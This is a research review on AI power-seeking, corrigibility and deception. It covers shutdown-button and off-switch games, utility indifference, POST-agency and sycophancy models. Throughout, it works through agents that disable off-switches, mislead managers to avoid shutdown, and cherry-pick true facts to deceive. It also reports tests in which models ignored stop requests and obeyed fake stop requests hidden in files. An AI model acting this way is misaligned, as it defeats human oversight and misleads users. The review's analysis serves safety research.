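A resource can be useful for many goals and still not be worth pursuing. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses the example of a billion dollars to separate the value of having a resource from the value of trying to get it. The money would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to become billionaires because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail.

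Gallow assumes that an agent's desires are random and that how much it wants one outcome is independent of how much it wants another. Such an agent tends to leave less to chance, to preserve its desires in many decisions, and to choose actions that allow more choices later. For example, if it can either take today's prize or wait and choose one of 99 later prizes, it will wait 99 times out of 100, because today's prize is its favourite only one time in 100.

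This resembles Turner and colleagues' result, but Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources or surviving. If a safe choice ends the game and a round of Russian roulette leads to further choices, the preference for having later choices can favour the roulette. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has a reason not to stop and gather resources.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the idea that agents seek power. He represents an agent's options as the set of probability distributions over outcomes it could bring about. If one choice extends this set in every direction, an agent that maximises expected utility and isn't indifferent to everything will almost certainly prefer it. Money, energy and computing capacity come close to doing this, though only in an idealised case where they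 help with every goal.

Most real choices involve a trade-off, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can predict such choices without some knowledge of the agent's goals. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets an agent rule out any one of them and makes the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 1/4 and leaves the rest at 1/12 each. An agent that cares only about avoiding one outcome will take the first option, while an agent that wants only one outcome will take the second, which gives it a 1/4 chance instead of 1/9. Near-absolute power is the exception, since it would appeal to almost any agent unless the agent was already doing very well or had to give up a lot to get it.

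These proofs assume that agents maximise expected utility. Some writers argue that training will produce such agents because agents that don't maximise expected utility would accept sure losses. Tarsney is sceptical and cites a 2023 critique by Elliott Thornley.

Tarsney also points out that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept anyone's choice of toppings, each has complete power over the order. Conflict arises when they want different things and won't give way. The amount of power matters too. Thorstad gives the example of wanting a monthly salary but being unwilling to rob a bank, although money is useful in both cases. The theorems give reasons to watch for power-seeking, but they don't predict how often a particular agent will seek power or how far it will go.

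### Penalising changes in what an agent can achieve

*Attainable utility preservation* is a training method that tries to limit such changes without a list of forbidden actions. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent its main reward R and a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. The penalty for an action a in state s is

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

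Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could earn under auxiliary goal i if it began with action a, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent's training reward is then

R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a)/SCALE(s),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. SCALE(s) can be the total of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), which is what the agent could achieve under the auxiliary goals after doing nothing for a step. With this choice, a given gain costs a powerful agent less than a weak one.

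The penalty applies to gains as well as losses. An agent that hides in a factory so that nobody can switch it off has increased its ability to pursue most goals, and a penalty on losses alone would permit this. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of related methods, notes that the penalty gives the agent a reason not to amass power. In small grid environments, five random auxiliary goals were enough for Turner and colleagues' agent to avoid side effects such as irreversibly pushing a crate into a corner.

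The effect on slow accumulation depends on the *baseline*, the situation with which the method compares the agent's action. The formula above compares each action with doing nothing at that step, but a designer could choose another baseline:

| Baseline | An agent that has gone from 9 options to 99 | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state | Pays for the whole gain at every step while it keeps the options | Also pays for changes it didn't cause |
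| Never having acted | Pays for the whole gain at every step while it keeps the options | Has a reason to undo good work |
| Doing nothing at this step | Paid for each small gain once and pays nothing to keep the options | Earlier gains become part of the baseline |

A side-effect penalty that measures change from the starting state would penalise an agent because the hands of a clock had moved. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) reports that this baseline leads agents to interfere with events around them. If the penalty instead measures the difference from what would have happened had the agent done nothing, an agent that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from disposal may collect the reward and then throw the vase away, because the penalty continues for as long as the vase is intact.

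The third baseline, stepwise inaction, avoids both problems but does little to prevent gradual accumulation. In the uniform example, the gains from going from 9 options to 99 total 0.09, but each added option contributes less than 0.01. If the reward from each new option exceeds the small penalty for adding it, the agent will keep adding options.

This baseline can also discourage an agent from giving back resources, such as a server. Returning the server changes what the agent can achieve, so it incurs a separate penalty. The second baseline encourages the return for the same reason that it encourages throwing away the vase.

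Comparing single steps can also miss a delayed effect. Suppose an agent will shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary goal is to stay on. If it does nothing now, it can still disable the switch at the next step, so disabling it now appears to gain only one step of activity. With a discount factor γ of 0.996, the penalty is therefore 1, whereas it would be 250 if disabling the switch were compared with actual shutdown. Turner and colleagues found that an agent with the one-step penalty failed this test. They fix the problem by predicting what would happen if the agent did nothing for several steps after either choice.

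*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) identifies further limits of the original method: it requires computing the best achievable result for every auxiliary goal, offers no principled way to choose λ for a desired level of safety, and gives no guarantee about how often violations will occur. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), covers both the penalty and the theorems. Turner acknowledges that the thesis offers no reliable way to prevent power-seeking.

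### Needed and excess resources

Neither the definition of power nor the penalty mentions what the task requires. Suppose four agents each rent ten servers, which give them the same power. Whether they took too much depends on the facts in this table:

| Job needs | Manager allows | Agent returns | Judgement | When a reviewer can tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | No excess | After the job |
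| 1 | 10 | 10 | Nine unnecessary servers, within its authority | Once it is clear what the job required |
| 10 | 3 | 10 | Useful servers, beyond its authority | At the fourth server |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | One server kept without a reason | After the job |

People may disagree about how many resources a task needs. If one server would finish the job in ten hours and ten would finish it in one, the number needed depends on the deadline. A manager who allowed ten servers may have been planning for the worst case rather than telling the agent to use them all. A reviewer therefore needs the instructions and the deadline as well as the rental records, and tests of resource-gathering have to specify the instructions and deadline in advance.

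An agent can return resources but keep the ability to acquire more. For example, it might give back all ten of its servers but keep a working copy of the key it used to rent them. The list of active servers would be empty, but the agent could rent ten more the next day. A reviewer can look for this by comparing what the agent could do before the job with what it can do afterwards, and asking whether anyone authorised the difference.

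## Formal accounts of deference to human control

An agent that has gathered too much access is less dangerous if people can still switch it off, but it might disable the switch or persuade people not to use it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) lists five conditions that an agent with a shutdown button should meet. The table also shows how much a reviewer has to see to find a violation, which is an inference from the definitions of trace properties and hyperproperties.

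| Condition | One step, with its history | Later steps, other runs or other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down when someone presses the button | Enough if the agent carries on working | Needed if shutting down takes time |
| Do not prevent a press | Enough if the agent breaks the button | Needed if the agent changes what people know |
| Do not cause a press | Enough if the agent presses the button itself | Needed if it provokes people into pressing it |
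| Create only successors that also obey | Enough if the successor's code shows the fault | Needed otherwise, because the successor is another agent |
| Otherwise do the task | Rarely enough | Needed, because the work takes many steps |

Soares and colleagues state these conditions as requirements on the agent's *utility function*, which assigns a number to every possible course of events. The agent tries to make this number as high as it can. An agent can therefore fail a condition without ever misbehaving. For example, an agent that would disable the button if it could has the wrong incentives, even if it never gets the opportunity.

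### Making an agent indifferent to the button

Soares and colleagues use a model with three steps. The agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. Suppose the agent values finishing its task at 10 and shutting down after a press at 4, and the programmers press the button half the time. If the agent doesn't interfere, its expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. If it spends 1 unit of task value on a misleading report that cuts the chance of a press to 10%, its expected value is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5, so it misleads them.

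Making shutdown more valuable can create the opposite problem. If shutdown is worth 16, the agent expects 13 when it leaves the programmers alone. If it gives up 1 unit to alarm them, so that they press the button 90% of the time, it expects 15.3.

*Utility indifference*, a technique that Stuart Armstrong developed, tries to balance the two cases exactly. When someone presses the button, the agent receives a correction that depends on its first action, a:

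f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

U_N measures how well the agent does its task, and U_S measures how well it shuts down. A correction term added to the agent's utility makes the expected total the same whether or not anyone presses the shutdown button, so the agent won't give up any utility to change the chance of a press.

The correction also removes any reason to keep shutdown working in the systems the agent builds. Suppose the agent writes software for construction machines, and including a stop command takes slightly more effort. Omitting the command slightly raises the value of the task, and the correction raises the payoff after a press by the same amount, however badly U_S scores machines that keep running. The agent therefore omits it, which violates the condition on successors.

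The agent can also gain by causing the button to be pressed. In another example from Soares and colleagues, the agent receives 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. It builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. If nobody presses the button, the coin must have landed heads, so the "no press" case is worth 10, and the correction makes the "press" case worth 10 too. The agent's expected utility rises from 5 to 10, although the coin's odds haven't changed. Soares and colleagues found no utility function that met all five conditions.

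### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, take another approach, in which the agent tries to serve a person but isn't sure what the person wants. It has one possible action, worth U to the person, and three moves:

- It can bypass the switch and act, which yields U.
- It can wait. The person then allows the action, which yields U, or switches the agent off, which yields 0.
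- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.

A rational person who knows the action's value, U, allows it only if U is at least 0. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than the value of acting or switching off. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 30% chance that it is worth −10. Acting is worth 4 on average, switching off is worth 0, and waiting is worth 7 on average because the person will stop the action if it is worth −10.

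The result depends on the person's judgement. If the person makes the right decision with probability p in both cases, waiting is worth 7p − 3(1 − p). This falls below 4 when p is less than 0.7, so the agent then does better by acting without permission. An agent that is certain the action is worth 10 will bypass even a person who is right 99% of the time, since waiting is worth only 9.9. Sometimes we want the agent to bypass the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

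The person may also know less than the agent. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an agent that has code for deleting some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the agent knows whether the code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and these are the payoffs from running the code:

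| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits, the person does best by allowing the code only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the agent runs old code immediately and waits only with new code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. An agent that serves a perfectly rational person therefore has a reason to bypass the switch, unless it can tell the person everything it has observed. Garber and colleagues show that giving the person more but still incomplete information sometimes makes the best agent defer less.

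### Waiting in every round

Both games last one round. An agent can pass that test again and again and still escape control.

Suppose the office agent asks its manager before every action. In round one, it proposes moving a long job to a faster server, and the manager agrees without knowing that the stop button works only on the old server. In round two, it asks to start the next batch. Its summary is accurate but leaves out a rise in costs, and the manager agrees. In round three, the manager learns about the costs and presses the button, but the job keeps running.

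The agent waited for permission every time, but it had influenced what the manager saw, and an action the manager approved had made the switch useless. A reviewer could have caught the second problem by testing the switch after that action. The original game excludes both problems, because the person knows what the action is worth and the switch always works if the agent waits.

An agent's incentive to wait for a person's approval can change between rounds. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that it shrinks as the agent becomes more certain of what the person wants. An agent that learns from the person's answers might therefore wait at first but stop once it is confident enough to treat a refusal as a mistake.

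*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the original game to many states, with the agent choosing whether to act alone or ask. The original game is the special case in which the person always checks what the agent proposes and either permits it or shuts the agent down.

### Nayebi's five ranked utilities

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, doesn't rely on the agent's uncertainty. The construction rewards deference directly and gives it more weight than anything else. It has five parts, in order of rank:

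1. *Deference* is 1 if the agent waits for approval and −1 if it acts without approval or switches itself off.
2. *Switch access* is 0 if the agent leaves the chance that the off switch works unchanged, and negative otherwise.
3. *Truthfulness* is 1 if everything the agent tells the person is true and −1 otherwise.
4. *Low impact* is a form of attainable utility preservation for agents that can't observe the whole state. It is 0 at best and −1 at worst.
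5. *Task value* lies between −B and B.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of the five parts, with gaps between the weights that prevent lower parts from outweighing higher ones where the two conflict. For example, if B is 1 and the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, even the worst way of waiting scores higher than the best way of acting without approval. An agent that waits but lies, has the greatest possible impact and fails at the task scores 10 − 6 − 5 − 1 = −2, while an agent that acts without approval but is otherwise perfect scores −10 + 6 + 1 = −3.

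Nayebi proves that in a single round, every optimal agent of this kind waits whenever it can, keeps the switch working, tells the truth and has the least possible impact, and only then pursues the task. The theorem holds even if the person is irrational, but it assumes that the five scores are accurate, that the task value has a limit, and that the smallest possible impact penalty is large enough to outweigh the task.

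The agent waits because waiting earns the largest reward, so the theorem is less surprising than it may seem. The proof also assumes that waiting never disables the switch, which fails in later rounds if the person approves something like the server move. Deference doesn't guarantee a good result. In one of Nayebi's examples, the agent defers perfectly, but the overseer approves everything, including an action worth −2 when shutdown would have been worth −1.

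### Deference over many rounds

For interactions that last many rounds, Nayebi adds two requirements. No action may increase the expected loss of human control compared with doing nothing, and every agent that the original agent creates must meet the same conditions. The loss of control is a number between 0 and 1, and the designer decides how much each kind of action adds to it. In the office example, the first requirement would rule out the server move only if the designer had realised that moving a job could put it out of the button's reach.

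The theorem for many rounds allows for imperfect learning and planning. Over T rounds, the probability of at least one failure satisfies

P(failure) ≤ (ε_plan + 4ε_score/(1 − γ)) · C · (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + ... + 1/γ^(T−1)).

- A failure is any round in which the agent lies, acts without approval, switches itself off or has more impact than necessary.
- ε_score is the largest error in the learned scores for a round, and ε_plan is how far the agent's policy falls short of the best one.
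- γ is the discount rate, as in the definition of power.
- C is a constant that gets smaller as the gaps between the weights widen.

The last factor grows very quickly. With γ = 1/4 and ten rounds, it is 349,525, so even if C were 1, the combined error would have to be below about 0.000003 for the bound to be informative. The actual failure rate could be much lower than the bound, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

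The proof also needs a low discount factor γ, below 1/2 and in some cases below 1/3. Nayebi suggests limiting the size of rewards when γ is higher, but doesn't derive the bound for that case. At γ = 1/4, a reward ten steps away counts for less than a millionth of its value. In the theorems of Turner and colleagues and of Krakovna and Kramar, agents have the strongest reasons to avoid shutdown when γ is close to 1, so Nayebi's guarantee covers the short-sighted agents that have the least reason to resist.

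A separate bound covers gradual loss of control, assuming no failure occurs. The chance that the loss ever exceeds λ over T rounds is at most exp(−λ²/2T). This bound is weak over ten rounds, where it allows up to a 96% chance that the loss exceeds 0.9.

In a later version of the paper, Nayebi acknowledges that the results aren't a ready-made solution for current language models. That version also addresses true but misleading statements, which the truthfulness score allows. Nayebi relies on the low-impact score to block those that lead to irreversible outcomes.

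### Checking an agent that someone has altered

All of this assumes the agent keeps its five utilities. If a hacker rewrites them, someone has to check the altered agent from scratch. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the conditions.

The proof uses the halting problem, which is to decide whether an arbitrary program will eventually stop. For any program, one can build an agent that runs the program and disables the off switch if the program stops. A checker that could always tell whether such an agent is safe could also tell whether any program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible. The result assumes unlimited time and a checker that works for every agent. It doesn't rule out verifying a particular agent, and it doesn't apply to the finite agents that Franco and Gershenson consider.

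With a fixed horizon, the checker can run the agent repeatedly in a simulator and estimate how often it breaks the conditions. Nayebi shows that the check takes a manageable amount of time and can keep the agent's details private. The number of steps must not grow too quickly with the size of the agent's description, and the simulator must match the real environment.

However, the test is weaker than the definition of safety it is meant to check. The definition requires a zero chance of violation within the horizon, but an agent passes the test if its estimated violation rate is below 1/4. An agent that disables its switch in one run out of ten would break the definition, yet it would almost certainly pass with enough runs. A stricter threshold would catch more agents like this.

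### Preferences between trajectories of the same length

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, examines Elliott Thornley's theorem about why an agent might resist shutdown. The agent can prevent its shutdown button from being pressed, cause a press, or leave the button alone. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects after one will reliably prevent the press.

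*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes removing that preference. The agent would have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, a condition abbreviated as POST. It could prefer a ten-step trajectory with two finished reports to a ten-step trajectory with one, but would have no preference between either of them and a fifty-step trajectory.

Lacking a preference is different from being indifferent. If the agent were indifferent between the fifty-step trajectory and each of the ten-step ones, consistency would require it to be indifferent between one report and two. The agent must instead leave trajectories of different lengths unranked, much as someone might be unable to rank two very different careers.

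Thornley proves that POST and some further conditions imply "Neutrality+", meaning that the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of different trajectory lengths. Suppose an agent will finish 5 reports if it runs for ten steps and 30 if it runs for fifty, with equal chances of each. Blocking the shutdown button would raise the chance of the long run to 90%, but the agent would finish one fewer report in either case. An ordinary agent expects to finish 17.5 reports if it doesn't block the button (0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 30) and 26.5 if it does (0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 29), so it blocks. A Neutrality+ agent compares 5 with 4 for the short run and 30 with 29 for the long one. Blocking is worse in both, so it doesn't block. If blocking didn't reduce the number of reports, the Neutrality+ agent would be indifferent.

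Developers need a way to tell whether an agent lacks these preferences. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, train agents with a reward that penalises repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length, so that the agents learn to choose lengths at random. Their measure of *neutrality* is

−Σ P(L = l) · log₂ P(L = l),

where P(L = l) is the probability that the agent's policy produces a trajectory of length l. With two possible lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, 0.47 if it chooses one of them 90% of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one.

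A single trajectory cannot show whether an agent is neutral between short and long runs, because a perfectly neutral agent and one that always extends its run could both produce the same long run. Ten long runs in a row would be strong evidence against neutrality, since a neutral agent would produce them with a probability of only 1 in 1,024. Detecting a 55% preference for long runs would take several hundred runs.

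### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad's main objection to neutral agents is that they perform worse than ordinary ones. In one grid game, an agent has two steps to collect coins but can press a button to get three more steps. Suppose it can collect one coin in the short game and two in the long one. An ordinary agent presses the button and gets two coins, while a neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 1.5. If the long game offered 100 coins, the ordinary agent would get all 100 and the neutral agent would average 50.5.

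Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness doesn't capture this loss, because it compares the agent's result with the best possible result for each length, so both agents score 1. Thorstad compares neutral agents to someone who reasons that they'll be better off not paying tax whether or not they go to jail, and ignores that not paying makes jail more likely.

Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues are aware of this loss of coins. One can also defend the loss as the purpose of the method. In this game the button postpones the agent's shutdown, and an agent that will press it for more coins may also resist people who want to end the game early. Whether protection against such resistance is worth the lost coins depends on how likely agents are to resist without the method.

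Thorstad thinks the theorems haven't shown that resistance is likely where it would matter most, when an agent is about to cause a catastrophe and someone tells it to stop. A dog may want to eat something it found in the street but prefer to drop it once its owner says so. Likewise, a request to shut down gives an agent evidence that continuing is dangerous. If the agent also cares about people's wishes, it will see a difference between obeying the request and evading it. Thornley's theorem assumes that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button and cares only about what happens afterwards.

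According to Thorstad, Thornley argues that it would be hard to train an agent to dislike tampering and hard to make one that always does what we want. Thorstad replies that an agent can fall well short of perfect obedience and still heed an urgent warning. This reply is reasonable for requests that someone has already made, but it is less reassuring about the server move, which put the job out of reach before the manager had any reason to make one.

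### Compliance when little is at stake

Thorstad also argues that resistance in harmless tests is weak evidence of resistance in a catastrophe. Compliance in harmless tests is likewise weak evidence of deference, because an agent with nothing to lose by stopping may stop whether or not it would accept correction when more was at stake. Soares and colleagues describe an extreme case, an agent that does what its programmers want only until it is powerful enough to avoid correction. Until then, its trajectories could be identical to those of an agent that truly defers.

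In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests at ten points in recorded coding tasks and gave the agents a way to check who sent them. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply with 0.9% of requests in one set of tasks and 11.7% in another, so compliance in one setting was a poor guide to compliance elsewhere.

Unfinished work gives an agent a small incentive to continue. In a set of software repair tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro failed to comply 1.6% of the time near the start of the record and 6.1% near the end, and agents more often cited being nearly finished as the reason. But Qwen's rate of non-compliance fell from 21.6% to 2.9% in a set of command-line tasks, mainly because it was less likely to treat later requests as suspicious.

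Stopping can also be the wrong response, because an agent that stops for anyone isn't deferring to the people in charge. Biyani and colleagues hid fake stop requests in files and query results that the agents would read, and gave the agents no way to check who had sent them. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 requests and Qwen for none.

These tests measure how an agent responds to a request it has already received. To find out whether it would have prevented the request from arriving, testers would have to give it an opportunity and an incentive to do so earlier in the task.

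## Formal accounts of deception and misleading truths

A reviewer can sometimes find a falsehood by checking one message against the facts. If the office agent writes that it sent the report on Tuesday but the mail server recorded it on Wednesday, the statement is false. Deception depends instead on what the agent intended and what someone came to believe.

Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, separate lying from deception in an economic model. A sender knows something about a true value θ and sends a report r, hoping that the receiver's estimate of θ will be high. The sender's payoff is

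P(r) − (c/2)(r − s − x)² − (e/2)(P(r) − E[θ|s])².

- P(r) is the receiver's estimate after reading the report.
- s is the sender's private information, and x is a flaw in the available language, so s + x is the literally correct report.
- c is the cost of lying, which grows with the distance from the literally correct report.
- e is the cost of deception, which grows with the gap between the receiver's estimate and the sender's own.

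Whether a statement is true doesn't determine whether it misleads people. Suppose every seller on a website describes used laptops as one grade better than they are, and every buyer knows it. Calling a good laptop "excellent" is then false but misleads nobody, while a newcomer who truthfully writes "good" leads buyers to expect something worse. The newcomer hasn't deceived buyers in the everyday sense, because they didn't intend to mislead them.

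In this model, a heavier penalty for lying reduces exaggeration, but it also makes the sender pass on more of the flaws in the language, so the receiver's estimate becomes less precise. A heavier penalty for deception has the opposite effects. A rule against false statements is easier to enforce than a rule against misleading people, but it can't replace that rule.

### A causal definition

Francis Rhys Ward and co-authors defined deception in terms of cause and effect in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). Sahbane, Ward and Åslund applied the definition to a small game in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023). A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It knows its type and chooses to defend or retreat. A second player sees this choice and decides whether to attack, but gains from attacking only if the signaller is weak.

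The signaller earns 2 for avoiding an attack and 1 for doing what suits its type, which is defending if it is strong and retreating if it is weak. A weak signaller therefore has these payoffs:

| | Second player attacks | Second player holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Defend | 0 | 2 |
| Retreat | 1 | 3 |

Suppose the signaller always defends, and the second player attacks only after a retreat. Neither can gain by changing its policy alone. The signaller deceives the second player if three conditions hold:

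- The signaller intentionally causes the second player's decision.
- The second player has a false belief.
- The signaller does not share that belief.

Belief and intention both depend on what the players would do in other circumstances. A player believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the claim was false. When a weak signaller defends, the second player holds back, as it would if it had seen that the signaller was strong. It would have attacked if it had seen that the signaller was weak, so it falsely believes that the signaller is strong.

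To test for intention, we fix the second player's decision at holding back and ask what the signaller would then choose. In the table, a weak signaller would retreat and earn 3 instead of 2, so it defends only because defending prevents an attack. The signaller also doesn't believe that it is strong, since it would defend whether it was strong or weak. A speaker who doesn't care whether a claim is true can therefore meet the third condition.

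A reviewer could apply the same tests to the office agent that falsely told its manager the report contained nothing confidential:

- Would the manager have acted differently if she had seen the password in the report? If she would have changed it, her inaction shows that she believes the agent.
- Would the agent have answered differently if it had recognised tulip-44 as the password? If so, it made an honest mistake.
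- Would the agent have given the same answer if the manager was going to leave the password unchanged anyway? If it would have told the truth, it gave the false answer to influence her.

The third question concerns a situation that may never arise in ordinary use. A tester could create it by rerunning the task with a notice that nobody can change passwords until Monday, but the notice might affect the agent in other ways. The definition also concerns how an agent would adapt its policy, and a model that has finished training may not adapt.

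Sahbane and colleagues' program checks every possible setting of the game, which is practical only because their games are tiny and last one step. In their second game, a signaller knows a number and the other player bets on it. One deceptive policy reports the number correctly nine times out of ten and lies only when the signaller gains more from a wrong bet. The other player still does best by following the signal, and an observer who sees a single true report can't distinguish this policy from an honest one.

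The second game also shows why preventing deception differs from preventing influence. When Sahbane and colleagues removed the signaller's influence on the other player during training, the signaller became honest in the first game but learned nothing useful in the second, where helping the other player also requires influencing them. A method that rejected policies only if they failed the deception test found the best honest policy in both games.

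### Definitions without intention

Some researchers leave intention out of their definitions because it is hard to establish. *AI Deception* (2025) defines a signal as deceptive if it systematically produces false beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the signaller's favour. *ASSERT* (2026), which describes a method for auditing chatbots, counts any misrepresentation that matters to the user, because a transcript doesn't reveal intent. This makes sense for an auditor who wants to protect users, because a false impression can harm them whether or not anyone intended it.

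The mechanism behind a deceptive output matters more when developers want to know what they have built. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, it trades and then denies it. That trajectory looks deceptive, but the system didn't choose the denial for its effect on anyone.

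Many runs would reveal the coins' role, because the system would deny trading equally often whether or not it had traded. Shkolnikov proposes a similar comparison for language models. If a model favours denying trades it made but doesn't favour confessing to trades it never made, the advantage of misleading people probably contributes to the preference. In experiments on two families of open-weight models, Shkolnikov found some behaviour that looked deceptive but didn't come from the proposed mechanism. In other cases, changing what the recipient knew changed the model's preference for a deceptive answer, which is much better evidence of deception.

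Even then, the strategy may have come from the prompt or the training data. The source affects how developers should fix the problem, but the listener is just as misled either way.

### Five true reports out of ten

An agent can mislead someone without making a false statement. Suppose a manager asks whether a supplier's servers are reliable, and the agent finds ten independent test results. Five are each twice as likely if the servers are reliable as if they are unreliable, and the reverse is true of the other five. The manager starts with even odds that the servers are reliable.

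Bayes' rule multiplies her odds by the likelihood ratio of each result. The full set gives 2⁵ × (1/2)⁵ = 1, so the odds stay even. If the agent reports only the five favourable results, the odds rise to 2⁵ = 32 to 1, a probability of 97%.

If the agent sends these results one at a time, the odds double with each message, from 1 to 32. Every message is true and relevant, and no single one creates the false impression. A reviewer could read all five and still miss the problem without a record of the results the agent left out. The reviewer might also have to wait to see whether the agent sends the other five, but the delay itself causes harm if the manager signs a contract before they arrive.

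The figure of 32 to 1 holds if the manager takes the five results as a fair account. If she knows that there were ten results and that the agent reports only good ones, she can infer that the other five were bad and return to even odds. If she had asked for the strongest case for the supplier, the same five messages would be a proper answer.

*AVCORP* (2026) lists this kind of cherry-picking alongside misframing, which puts accurate information in a misleading context, and strategic omission, which arranges a true account so that the gaps lead to a false conclusion.

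*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) measures how much a dialogue misleads a listener by "belief misalignment", the increase in the error of the listener's beliefs divided by the number of statements the speaker made. Suppose an agent sends a manager five messages selected to suggest that her servers are reliable. If the servers are unreliable, her error rises from 0.5 to 0.97, or 0.094 per message. If they happen to be reliable, the same messages score −0.094, because the measure tracks how far her beliefs move from the truth and not whether the agent gave her a fair account.

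An experiment by Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, suggests that real people are vulnerable to selective evidence too. They asked 557 people to guess the rule behind the sequence 2, 4, 6, which was that all three numbers are even. Over three rounds, a chatbot running GPT-5.1 gave further examples:

| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence, out of 100 |
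|---|---|---|
| At random from a list that fitted the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To fit the rule but contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit both the rule and the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about choosing examples | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Someone who guesses "numbers that go up by two" and then sees 8, 10, 12 gets a correct example but learns little. The last row is the most worrying because nobody had told the chatbot to confirm people's guesses. The confidence figures are less certain than they look because 16.1% of the random group gave no final rating, compared with 1.8% of the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. The task was also a number puzzle with nothing at stake.

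### Flattery over a long conversation

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a chatbot's choice of evidence depends on what the user has just said. Sycophancy is a bias towards agreeing with users, and delusional spiralling is growing confidence in a false belief over a long conversation. Chandra and colleagues cite almost 300 real cases documented by the Human Line Project.

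In their model, a user wants to know whether a claim is true, such as that vaccines are safe. The claim is true, but she starts out 50% confident. Each round has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion. The chance that she voices either side equals her current confidence in it.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts. Each supports the truth with probability 3/5 and the falsehood with probability 2/5.
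3. With probability f, the chatbot flatters her by reporting whatever most increases her confidence in the opinion she has just voiced, even if it has to invent it. Otherwise, it reports one of the two facts at random.
4. The user updates her confidence by Bayes' rule.

Chandra and colleagues first assume that the user believes the chatbot is unbiased. They then consider a chatbot that can report only true facts, and a user who knows that the chatbot may flatter her but not how often. For each flattery rate f from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1, they simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds and counted those in which the user ever became 99% confident of a false claim.

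| | User who trusts the chatbot | User who knows it may flatter |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot may invent facts | More spirals than with an unbiased chatbot from f = 0.1 upwards, reaching half of conversations at f = 1 | Far fewer, but still more than with an unbiased chatbot from f = 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Chatbot may report only true facts | Fewer than with invented facts, but more than with an unbiased chatbot from f = 0.1 upwards | More than with an unbiased chatbot from f = 0.2 upwards |

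It may seem odd that true facts can lead an ideal reasoner astray when most of them support the truth. Consider a chatbot that always flatters but never invents anything. If the user voices the false view, the chatbot can support it unless both facts favour the truth, so it succeeds 1 − (3/5)² = 64% of the time. If she voices the true view, it supports the falsehood only when both facts do, which happens (2/5)² = 16% of the time. If q is her confidence in the falsehood, the chance that the next message supports it is

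0.64q + 0.16(1 − q) = 0.16 + 0.48q.

At q = 0.5 this is 40%, the same as with an unbiased chatbot. But once q passes about 71%, the next message is more likely to support the falsehood than the truth, and she tends to move further from the truth. Each message multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5, so she passes this point once she has seen three more messages for the falsehood than for the truth. If the conversation could go on indefinitely, she would become 99% confident of the falsehood about 15% of the time, compared with 0.8% for an unbiased chatbot.

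Knowing about flattery helps the user because she can learn to discount what she hears. When a chatbot that invents facts flatters her most of the time, she notices quickly, and spirals become less common again. Occasional flattery is harder to tell apart from real evidence. Against this user, a chatbot that flatters by selecting true facts is more effective at causing spirals than one that invents them. Chandra and colleagues attribute this to the fainter statistical traces that selection leaves.

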